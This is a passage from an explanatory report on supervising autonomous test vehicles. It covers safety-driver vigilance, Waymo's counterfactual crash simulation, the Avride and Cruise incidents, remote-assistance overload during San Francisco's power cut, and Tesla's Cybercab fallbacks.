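In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) treat the vehicle and its safety driver as one combined system. The software fails dangerously at some rate, and the driver fails to correct some share of those failures. Multiplying the two gives the rate of harm:

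*H* = *F* × *M*

Here *F* is the number of dangerous failures per mile, and *M* is the share of those failures that the driver misses by reacting too late or doing the wrong thing.

Suppose the software fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one failure in 1,000. The trial then causes one harm per million miles. Engineers then make the software fail a hundred times less often. Harm would fall a hundredfold if the driver stayed equally reliable, but if he has so little to do that he now misses one failure in 50, it falls only fivefold. The table, whose numbers are all invented, adds a possible stage in between.

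| Stage | Miles between dangerous failures | Failures the driver misses | Miles between harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| Middle | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 500,000 |
| Late | 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 5 million |

In the middle stage, the software is ten times better than at the start, but the trial is twice as dangerous. *M* might change so much because drivers see dangerous failures far less often as the software improves. At an average of 25 mph, the early driver deals with about one in a 40-hour week. The late driver sees about one in two years of full-time work, and may leave the job before seeing any.

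Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision gets harder as the software matures. They want a developer to show that the driver will be alert and can manage the failures that occur, and that those failures are of a kind people can supervise. The last condition matters because *M* is an average over very different failures. A driver may catch nearly every failure to slow for a red light but few sudden swerves. If engineers fix the gradual failures first, the remaining ones will be those the driver is worst at catching.

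### Watching a system that seldom fails

Simulator experiments suggest that people get worse at monitoring an automated car the longer they do it. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) tested whether watching the road during automated driving wears down attention. In *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), 22 young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. They pressed a button whenever they saw a vehicle stopped in a dangerous position at an intersection, a hazard the automation could not detect. By the end of the drive, they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly. They also found the task stressful.

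Rice University (2019) describes a follow-up study with 60 licensed drivers. Rice Magazine reports that their accuracy in detecting hazards fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes, and was at best about 88% even in the first ten minutes. Harm depends on missed hazards, so a small fall in accuracy can matter a lot. A 7% fall from 88% leaves about 82%, which raises the share of missed hazards from 12% to 18%, or by half.

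Putting these miss rates straight into the formula would be a mistake, because judging whether a stopped car sticks out too far is harder than noticing that your own car is heading for a wall, and a volunteer in a simulator can't get hurt. The decline over time probably applies better to safety drivers, who also spend long periods watching for rare events. It may also start early. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier studies as reason to expect signs of fatigue within 15 minutes of automated driving if the driver has nothing else to do.

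Google obtained more realistic evidence on public roads in 2012 and 2013, before its self-driving project became Waymo. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, describes how employees from outside the project supervised an experimental system on freeways. These employees had two hours of training and knew the company was monitoring them. Some still used personal devices extensively or took their hands off the wheel for long periods, and a few fell asleep. Every participant was clearly inattentive at least once. Careless behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, but in only 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes.

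Part of that difference arises because a longer session leaves more time for at least one lapse. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the chance of a lapse in any given minute stayed constant, a session would need to last about an hour and a half to reach 66%. So unless the long sessions were very long, attention probably also got worse during them.

These employees were not professional test drivers, who have more training and can lose their jobs for using a phone. But even trained professionals can have lapses. Favaro and colleagues cite aviation research that recorded microsleeps, or very brief episodes of sleep, in airline pilots. There is less evidence about professional drivers. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues ran an on-road experiment with eight professional driving assessors, but they designed it to help licensing organizations judge how well people use automated lane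 keeping. Eight people are also far too few to distinguish a miss rate of one in 50 from one in 1,000.

### The time a takeover leaves

A safety driver often gets no alarm, because the software can't warn about an obstacle it has not detected. *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) used a simulator to study "silent" failures, in which the automation stops working without a warning. In the study, a visual task unrelated to driving affected both how drivers responded and where they looked.

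Even an attentive driver has to work out that the software has failed. Suppose a test car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) towards a stationary van, and normally brakes for obstacles at 3 m/s². It should start to brake about 30 metres from the van. Until then, a car that has failed to detect the van behaves the same as one that has detected it. Braking hard at 7 m/s², the car needs almost 13 metres to stop. That leaves 17 metres, or about 1.3 seconds, for the driver to notice that the car isn't slowing, move a foot to the brake and press it.

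If the car normally braked at 2 m/s² instead, it would start braking 45 metres away and the driver would have 2.4 seconds. Gentle, early braking makes a test car easier to supervise as well as more comfortable. A developer can improve *M* this way without changing anything about the driver.

A cautious driver could brake before the 30-metre point every time, but engineers would then never learn what the software would have done. They learn the most when the driver waits until the last possible moment to intervene, which is also when bystanders are least protected.

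### Training, partners and cameras

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes guidance, J3018, for testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads. It defines the person in the driver's seat as a specially trained person who can use the vehicle's ordinary controls to respond safely to unexpected behaviour, including in hazardous situations. PAS 1884, from the British Standards Institution, covers safety operators in on-road trials, and Favaro and colleagues cite it to support training operators rigorously and making sure they are fit for duty.

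They also criticize both documents for mentioning fatigue only briefly, in connection with the need for driver monitoring. A more serious complaint is that, under the American guidance, drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialized training than drivers of early ones. That makes sense if training is mainly about handling a car that misbehaves every few minutes, but the harder task may be staying alert in a car that hardly ever does.

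The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry programme linked to SAE, wrote a voluntary best practice that complements J3018 and describes the job in much more detail. Candidates should have held a licence for at least three years, have no serious driving violations in the past three, and pass a drug test. They should train in a classroom, then on a closed course, and finally under supervision on public roads. On the closed course, trainers introduce faults so that drivers can practise taking over, but AVSC says nobody should ever introduce faults in traffic. Before each trip, or at least daily, staff should brief the crew on software changes and known limitations.

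Practising with staged faults addresses one of the main weaknesses in the example above. A driver who would otherwise face a dangerous failure once in two years can practise with ten staged ones in an afternoon. This keeps the takeover familiar, but it can't recreate the boredom of a long, uneventful shift.

AVSC's baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the roads, the maturity of the system and how much rest the driver has had. In the simulator experiments, detection fell within 40 minutes, well before the first break is due, although the schedule looks generous by the standards of ordinary driving. AVSC admits that no definitive research exists on maximum shift lengths and suggests borrowing a limit from another industry. American pilots may fly for eight or nine hours, bus drivers may drive for ten and truck drivers for eleven. These limits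 are a weak guide to supervision, because steering keeps a truck driver occupied and a pilot usually has more than two seconds to deal with a problem.

For early-stage testing, AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle, so that one can take notes and call out hazards while the driver watches the road. Uber had stopped using a second person before the Tempe crash, which seems to support the recommendation, but Waymo's experience suggests that the benefits are easy to overestimate. Favaro and colleagues report that the second operator sits to the side and can't see the driver's face properly. They also found that operators were reluctant to report a tired colleague or to admit their own tiredness in front of a colleague. Some took less responsibility for noticing their own fatigue because they assumed their partner would speak up. Waymo has a financial interest in this finding because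 one operator costs less than two, but the explanation is believable.

Adding a partner can reduce safety if it makes the driver less attentive. Suppose a driver alone misses one failure in 50. If a partner catches half of those in time, the pair misses one in 100. But if the driver relaxes because of the partner and starts to miss one in 20, the pair misses one in 40, which is worse than the driver did alone. Clear duties help to prevent this, and AVSC asks companies to define who is responsible for what.

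Cameras that track the driver's eyes can catch the most blatant lapses. AVSC recommends some form of driver monitoring, with either real-time warnings or regular reviews of the recordings. Uber had neither before the Tempe crash. However, a camera measures where drivers look, not whether they understand what they see. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that a better measure of engagement would include whether the driver recognizes the need to act.

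Waymo combines cameras with other measures to keep its safety drivers alert. Operators rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and a rating of six ("some signs of sleepiness") or worse prompts them to consider an extra break, followed by another survey. Supervisors can study the ratings to find shift patterns that tire people. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) adds that the monitoring system can send live video to remote human judges, and that operators get extra alerts and small mental tasks during monotonous driving. Francesca Favaro, who leads the company's research on safety practices, says in Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that technology alone isn't the solution.

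The mental tasks may keep a driver awake, but the simulator study by Louw and colleagues is a reason to avoid any task that requires looking away from the road. Waymo supports its framework with general research on fatigue and its own operating experience. A more direct test would randomly assign shifts to be worked with or without the tasks, then measure how quickly drivers respond to staged failures on a closed course at the end of the shift.

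### What Waymo's operators prevented

Collisions that a safety driver prevents can't be counted directly, so Waymo estimated their number with counterfactual simulation, which models what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to the 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. The paper also included 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

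After a disengagement, a switch from automated to manual control, Waymo simulates where the car would have gone if the software had kept driving. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the switch, and feeds the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software. Waymo then checks whether the simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.

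An overlap doesn't always mean a crash. Suppose the software begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that she isn't going to cross and resumes the original speed. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so in the first simulation the recorded car may drive through the slower Waymo. A real driver would probably have slowed down, so Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of how a person would respond, given a certain reaction time and a limited ability to brake or swerve. If the two vehicles still touch, the team counts a contact and estimates its severity.

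During the miles studied, Waymo vehicles had 20 real contacts, 19 on supervised trips and one in driverless mode. The simulation predicted that, if the operator had not taken over, another 27 disengagements would have led to contact and two of the real contacts would have been somewhat worse. On these figures, operators prevented 27 of the 46 contacts that would otherwise have occurred on supervised trips, or about 59%.

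The operators could do little to prevent most of the other 41%, so that figure is not evidence of inattention. In at least 13 of the 19 supervised contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while it was stationary or nearly so. Other road users' mistakes contributed to nearly all of the events, so the prevented contacts did not all result from software failures either. Eight of the real and simulated contacts were serious enough to set off an airbag, and Waymo attributes all eight at least partly to another road user. No real or simulated Waymo struck a pedestrian or cyclist, although in three cases a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a stationary one at low speed.

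The 27 prevented contacts amount to one per 226,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 9,000 hours of driving, or four and a half years of full-time work for one operator. Waymo's operators in Phoenix were therefore already working in conditions much like the late stage of the invented example, yet they appear to have prevented more contacts than occurred.

The method's main weakness is its model of other road users. For simplicity, Waymo used models that give a single response to each situation, although real people vary. At 30 mph, a driver who reacts 0.3 seconds later than the model assumes will travel another 4 metres before braking. The simulation may therefore miss a crash that a driver with slower reactions would have had, or record one that a driver with faster reactions would have avoided.

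These errors may not cancel out. Waymo found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of disengagements, which implies over 27,000 disengagements in total. Most were probably harmless, since the figure includes every switch to manual control. But if those with no simulated contact carried an average risk of contact of one in 1,000, they would add about 27 contacts and double the number that operators prevented. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a model that allowed for a range of reactions could estimate these small risks, though it would be more complicated.

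Sometimes the result depends almost entirely on one assumption. In the study's only head-on collision, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react. That is reasonable for someone driving the wrong way at night, but if the simulated driver had swerved at the last moment, the study would not have counted a collision.

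Waymo built the behaviour models itself and keeps them proprietary, so outsiders can't easily rerun the cases with different reaction times. The company also had an interest in a low count, which would make its software look ready to drive alone. But it used the software version from the day of each event. Waymo had improved later versions using those disengagements, so running them would have made the results look too good.

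### Sixteen crashes with someone at the wheel

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, which later recalled its lane-changing software. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) counts 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, compared with 21 incidents in Avride's recall report. An operator was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes. Videos show the cars changing lanes into neighbouring vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that the cars hit a Dumpster and the door of a parked truck. The collision with the truck door led to the only reported injury, which was minor. Many of the crashes happened in Dallas, where Avride had offered rides to the public since December 2025.

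According to Jones, only one of the 16 crash reports noted that the operator tried to intervene. The Next Web gives the same count. The operators' success rate can't be calculated from crash reports, because they leave out every case in which the operator took over in time. Avride's operators would have missed 1% of similar failures if they corrected 1,584 during those months, and half if they corrected 16. Some may also have tried to brake or steer without anyone noting it. And in some of the crashes, as Jones points out, other drivers turned into the Avride cars.

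The same problem affects any count that starts with crashes. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented NHTSA's statistics on crashes under human supervision and stated that they supported no safety claims. Avride is better placed to find the real miss rate. It told the regulator that it had reviewed disengagements and near misses along with the crashes, and those are roughly the records it would need.

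Avride's explanation is that its cars could move sideways with little warning, leaving the operator "inadequate time to intervene effectively". This is plausible for a sudden swerve. If two cars, each 1.9 metres wide, are side by side in the centre of 3.5-metre lanes, the gap between them is 1.6 metres. A test car that swerves with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² will touch the other car in less than 1.3 seconds. To avoid a collision, an operator who can steer back at 4 m/s² has to begin within about one second of the start of the swerve, which at first looks like an ordinary lane change.

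The explanation fits the stationary objects less well. An attentive operator can normally see a Dumpster well in advance, and should have at least the second or two calculated earlier for the van. The operators may have expected the cars to go around these objects at the last moment, as the cars presumably had many times before. That would be automation complacency, but the public documents don't show what the operators were looking at or thinking.

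According to Avride's recall report, by April 27, 2026 the company had updated all affected cars with software that restricted their sideways movements and stopped lane changes when it identified a possible conflict. A further update, which had reached 60% of the fleet by August 8, warns the operator of a potential collision during a sideways movement. This could alert operators to some failures that would otherwise come without warning. It will help less if the warning relies on the same perception that caused the bad manoeuvre, because a car that fails to detect a van beside it can't warn the operator about it.

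The restrictions are probably the more valuable part, because they reduce *F* for the failures where *M* was likely to be high. Telling operators to pay more attention would not give them more time to react.

### Can car owners do the same job?

Tesla sells driver-assistance software to ordinary car owners. Fortune (2024) notes that neither Autopilot nor "Full Self Driving" can drive the car by itself, and that Tesla says drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Legally the owner is the driver, so this is not an open-road trial of an ADS, and AVSC's best practice does not cover it. But if a company keeps revising such software based on what happens in customers' cars, those customers are doing much of a safety driver's work.

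Owners do have some advantages. They are in the car and will pay for the damage, so they have a strong reason to avoid a crash. Many of their trips are short, and Google's employees were far less likely to behave carelessly in sessions under 15 minutes. Owners also tend to drive the same local roads, so they may learn where the software makes mistakes.

However, owners get almost none of the support that AVSC considers necessary for professionals. Nobody selects them, tests them for drugs, schedules their breaks or has them practise with staged faults. When an update changes how the car behaves, a test driver should be briefed before the next trip, whereas an owner may get release notes and ignore them. The Google employees, who resembled car owners more than professional test drivers, all became inattentive even though they had two hours of training and knew that someone might watch the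 footage. An in-car camera that warns owners when they look away can make up for some of this missing support, but it doesn't teach them how to recover from a swerve.

Small differences in reliability matter more when many owners use the software. Suppose a company has 200 test cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year, and 500,000 owners who each use its software for 5,000 miles a year. At one harm per 5 million miles, as in the late stage of the first example, the test fleet causes two harms a year and the owners' cars cause 500. To keep the owners' total to two, the software would have to fail 250 times less often, or the owners would have to be 250 times more reliable than professionals.

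Any harm caused while those customers supervised the software should be compared with the harm they would have caused by driving themselves, since they might well have driven the same 2.5 billion miles anyway. That comparison requires good data on when the software was on and what the driver did. NTSB says in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that inconsistent recording hinders crash investigations and NHTSA's oversight of defects in these driver-supervised systems. It blames the Department of Transportation and NHTSA for not specifying what data carmakers must record.

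## What protects bystanders when nobody sits at the wheel?

In a driverless car, nobody can brake for a pedestrian the software has missed. Developers rely instead on measures that prevent some failures and make others less harmful.

| Measure | Works against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, speed and weather | Hazards outside the limits; the severity of any crash | Failures in ordinary conditions inside the limits |
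| Redundant braking and steering | Broken hardware | Software that never commands the brakes |
| Independent collision avoidance | People and objects ahead that the main software misses | Hazards under the car; errors that both systems share |
| Minimal risk condition | A fault that prevents the car from continuing | Situations in which stopping, or moving to a stopping place, causes harm |
| Remote assistance | Slow problems, such as a blocked lane | Events that take seconds; many requests at once |
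| On-board monitor | Trouble that a person in the car can see coming | Sudden failures; failures that call for steering |
| External stop device | A misbehaving car in plain view | A car that has already stopped in the wrong place |
| Grounding the fleet | Repeats of a known failure | The first occurrence |

### Lower speeds and fewer roads

A car's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², and its braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*) at a deceleration of *a*, both grow with the square of its speed. Driving at 25 mph instead of 35, which is 29% slower, therefore roughly halves both the braking distance and the car's kinetic energy if it hits someone without braking.

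The benefit can be even larger in an emergency, because brakes remove the same amount of energy per metre at any speed. A car travelling at speed *v* with *d* metres left to brake at deceleration *a* hits at √(*v*² − 2*ad*), or stops in time if *v* is low enough. The next table is for a person who appears 15 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 7 m/s².

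| Speed | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 2.0 m | 3.2 m | Stops |
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 8.9 m | Stops |
| 35 mph | 4.7 m | 17.5 m | Hits at 22 mph |
| 45 mph | 6.0 m | 28.9 m | Hits at 37 mph |

Weather limits protect bystanders by keeping cars from driving in conditions that reduce their available deceleration, *a*. If rain reduces *a* from 7 to 4 m/s², a car has to slow from 25 to about 19 mph to keep the same braking distance.

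A speed cap needs a matching limit on where the car can drive, since a car doing 25 mph on a freeway endangers everyone behind it. Developers can then relax both limits in steps. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes a five-stage process for four German research vehicles. It began with manual driving at about 5 km/h and ended with driverless demonstrations on a test track, and a committee had to approve each stage. Regulators can also tighten limits, as California did when it ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

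### Backups that fail together

A driverless car needs a second way to brake and steer because no driver can take over if the first fails. Suppose each of two braking systems fails in one emergency stop out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in 100 million stops. But if one failure in a hundred is a common-cause failure, meaning that something such as a fault in a shared power supply disables both systems, they fail together about once in a million stops, a hundred times as often.

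Backup brakes don't help if the software fails to apply them. An independent collision-avoidance system, like the Volvo one that Uber switched off in Tempe, can brake when the main software doesn't. To be much use, it needs its own sensors or logic, because a second program that relies on the main software's list of objects will miss any pedestrian missing from that list.

When an automated driving system (ADS) can't continue safely, it seeks a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term is misleading, because the standard definition requires only a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may be far from minimal.

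Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, sorted faults into five grades. A car with a trivial fault finished its shift, and one with a tolerable fault completed its trip under stricter limits and went back to base. A more serious fault made the car pull over and park. If it lost part of its main driving function, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it lost all of that function, it stopped quickly in its lane. The scheme is sensible for a broken car on a normal street, but it helps less when nothing has broken and the software has misread the situation.

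### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The Cruise car stopped, then drove off again with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, a legal one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both deserve some caution. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024), from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published version of its analysis is heavily redacted.

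The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. In the table, zero is the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane for the Nissan's |
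| −4.7 | 15 mph | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 mph | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
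| 8.8 | 0 mph | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the woman survived her severe injuries.

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately, and their predicted paths crossed. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software repeatedly lost track of her. The Cruise car finally braked for an unidentified object in the road ahead.

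Exponent calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed, would have prevented contact. The command came about half a second later, after the car had covered two thirds of the distance to her. Exponent also concludes that the car might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This seems inconsistent with its own calculation, which leaves about 2.1 seconds between that collision and the last chance to brake. Its claim that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because Exponent expects people to need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

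Koopman objects that the car had earlier sped up by 8 mph while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. If it had stayed at 5.5 mph until she was out of its lane and then accelerated as it actually did, it would have been going about 10 mph when she landed in front of it. It would also have been some 20 metres further back, with plenty of room to stop. This illustrates why California's rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

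### When the protective response does the damage

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact had occurred. It inferred this from the object tracks from just before the impact. At that moment the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg, out to one side. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane.

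The car was already in that lane, but the digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the car's position and searched for a better one. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Exponent found no broken sensor, computer or brake that could have contributed, so backup hardware would have made no difference.

Pulling over normally protects people, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may get hit from behind or block an ambulance. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it, which is doubtful after a collision. Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a possible person. The car mistakenly registered a side impact, but even that meant it had probably just struck someone, and its rules still let it drive away without anyone checking.

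The car stopped because of a safeguard that Cruise had built for another purpose. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made one front wheel spin and the rear wheels turn at different rates. After 5.8 seconds, the software classified the mismatch as a vehicle fault and gradually stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A safeguard can therefore help in situations its designers never imagined, but it would be reckless to count on that.

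Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. It had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, which left them no time to intervene. They could have intervened if the car had waited for them. One of them had seen the woman on the hood. Koopman recommends that cars wait for remote staff after any detected collision. He suspects that Cruise's haste had something to do with public anger over its cars getting stranded and blocking traffic, which is plausible, though neither commissioned report establishes it. He also argues that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the initial impact.

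### Deciding to ground the fleet

Grounding the fleet protects people from a flaw that every car shares, but only once somebody recognizes the flaw. A passer-by called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team still classed it as a minor collision. The team raised it to the highest category two hours after the crash, and an engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning.

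Cruise kept its cars on the road after the crash. Its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event and pointed to the company's overall record, which was a reasonable argument because this was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50,000 miles a day (an assumed figure) had about a 20% chance of injuring another pedestrian in the 22 days before California suspended Cruise's driverless permit. But one injury is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the data would also fit a rate more than five times as high, which would have made another injury more likely than not. Cruise would have lost some fares by pausing briefly, at least until engineers understood why the car had moved, but the pause would have had almost no downside for bystanders.

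Regulators can also ground a fleet, but only if they know what happened. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. The firm found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead them. Even so, by relying on the video to show the dragging, Cruise risked leaving regulators without information they needed to protect the public.

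### When every car needs help at once

Having cars wait for human advice would have spared the woman in San Francisco much of her ordeal, but two years later in the same city, cars that waited for advice blocked a fire engine.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company added these checks out of caution during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars.

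Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help began to rise far above their usual volume. Cars waited at intersections for answers, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of them due to ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

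Where the cars stopped matters more than how often. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck.

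CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts that fleet at more than 2,500 cars, so each person covers about 36. That is plenty on a normal day, because cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry or a closed street, and their requests arrive at different times. In a power cut, many cars can need help for the same reason at the same time.

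A simplified example with invented numbers shows how abruptly the system can fail. Suppose 20 staff support 800 cars, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car needs help once every two hours, about seven of the staff are busy at a time, and a car almost never has to wait. Then the lights go out, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can answer only 20 requests a minute. In a steady state, the number of cars equals the rate of answers multiplied by the time a car takes to get from one answer to the next:

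800 = 20 × (10 + *W* + 1)

The average wait *W* is therefore 29 minutes, and about three quarters of the fleet is stopped at any moment. Doubling the staff to 40 cuts the wait to nine minutes, which is still far too long for a car stopped in an intersection. If the cars needed help only once an hour, the original 20 people could cope.

Reality was probably worse in that some robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS points out, so clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first. A remote worker who handles each car separately could answer a car's request correctly and still leave it with nowhere to go.

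Waymo mostly reduced the number of requests for human confirmation. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer checks, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. As a result, more cars will enter dark intersections without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings make that a reasonable risk, although people had approved some of them.

The cause is still somewhat disputed. CBS News reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base, whereas Waymo blames the volume of requests. Extra staff could handle more requests, but they can't help a car they can't reach, so it needs to be able to get out of the way by itself. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

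Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued in Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophes. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that the companies could handle an earthquake, which might knock out the lights, the mobile network and some of the roads at the same time.

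Suspending service was not a quick remedy either, because the cars had to return to base through the same dark streets. Waymo had them pull over and brought them back in groups. At 8:24 p.m., two and a half hours after the suspension, its chief executive said some were still on their way.

The fixes for dark signals did not end the wider problem of events that, like a power cut, affect many cars at once. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the city's holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies.

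### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

Tesla put human monitors in its first robotaxis and began trips without them in 2026. A monitor can see and hear the street directly and doesn't divide his attention among 36 cars. But a monitor with only a stop button can't steer around a cyclist, and has the same trouble staying alert as a safety driver.

Unlike most of its rivals, Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars as well as assist the software. A remote assistant answers a question or suggests a route, while the software on board still controls the car and watches for obstacles. When remote staff drive, they steer and accelerate while watching a screen, so a delayed picture or a poor view of the kerb becomes dangerous.

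Both remote-control crashes that Engadget describes happened in Austin. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help, and the remote operator who took over sped up before the car hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

Transmission delay alone is a poor explanation for the second crash. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres during a 0.3-second delay and roughly another 1.2 metres under hard braking. The barricade wasn't moving, so the operator more likely failed to see it properly or misjudged the distance. The monitors may have assumed that the person who had taken over knew what they were doing, much as Waymo's paired operators relied on each other to report fatigue. Either Tesla's automatic collision avoidance stays on during remote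 driving and prevented neither crash, or it switches off and Tesla has repeated Uber's mistake of disabling one protection when another takes over.

An external stop device avoids some of these problems because the person holding it has only one task. Loba and colleagues cite earlier research prototypes that relied on remote stop systems. Such a device suits a test track, where an engineer can watch a single vehicle throughout, much better than a city fleet, because people can't be posted everywhere the cars drive and a car that stops on command may block a tram line.

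### A car without pedals

Tesla's Cybercab removes another fallback because it has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. Tesla put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an inquiry the agency opened the same day, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and Tesla has done so for the Cybercab. NHTSA is examining the process and technical data behind that certification, including how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. A rule about the position of a brake pedal arguably has no purpose in a car that no human drives. The inquiry can establish whether Tesla followed the standards, most of which assume a human driver, but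 it does not test how well the software drives.

The missing controls matter most to bystanders after something has gone wrong. During the San Francisco power cut, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand. First responders moved at least two of those themselves, which they could do because a Waymo still has a steering wheel. The word "permanently" allows for controls that Tesla's staff could attach to a Cybercab, but a firefighter who finds one blocking the way to a fire is unlikely to have those controls.

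## Why is it hard to repeat what happened on the road?

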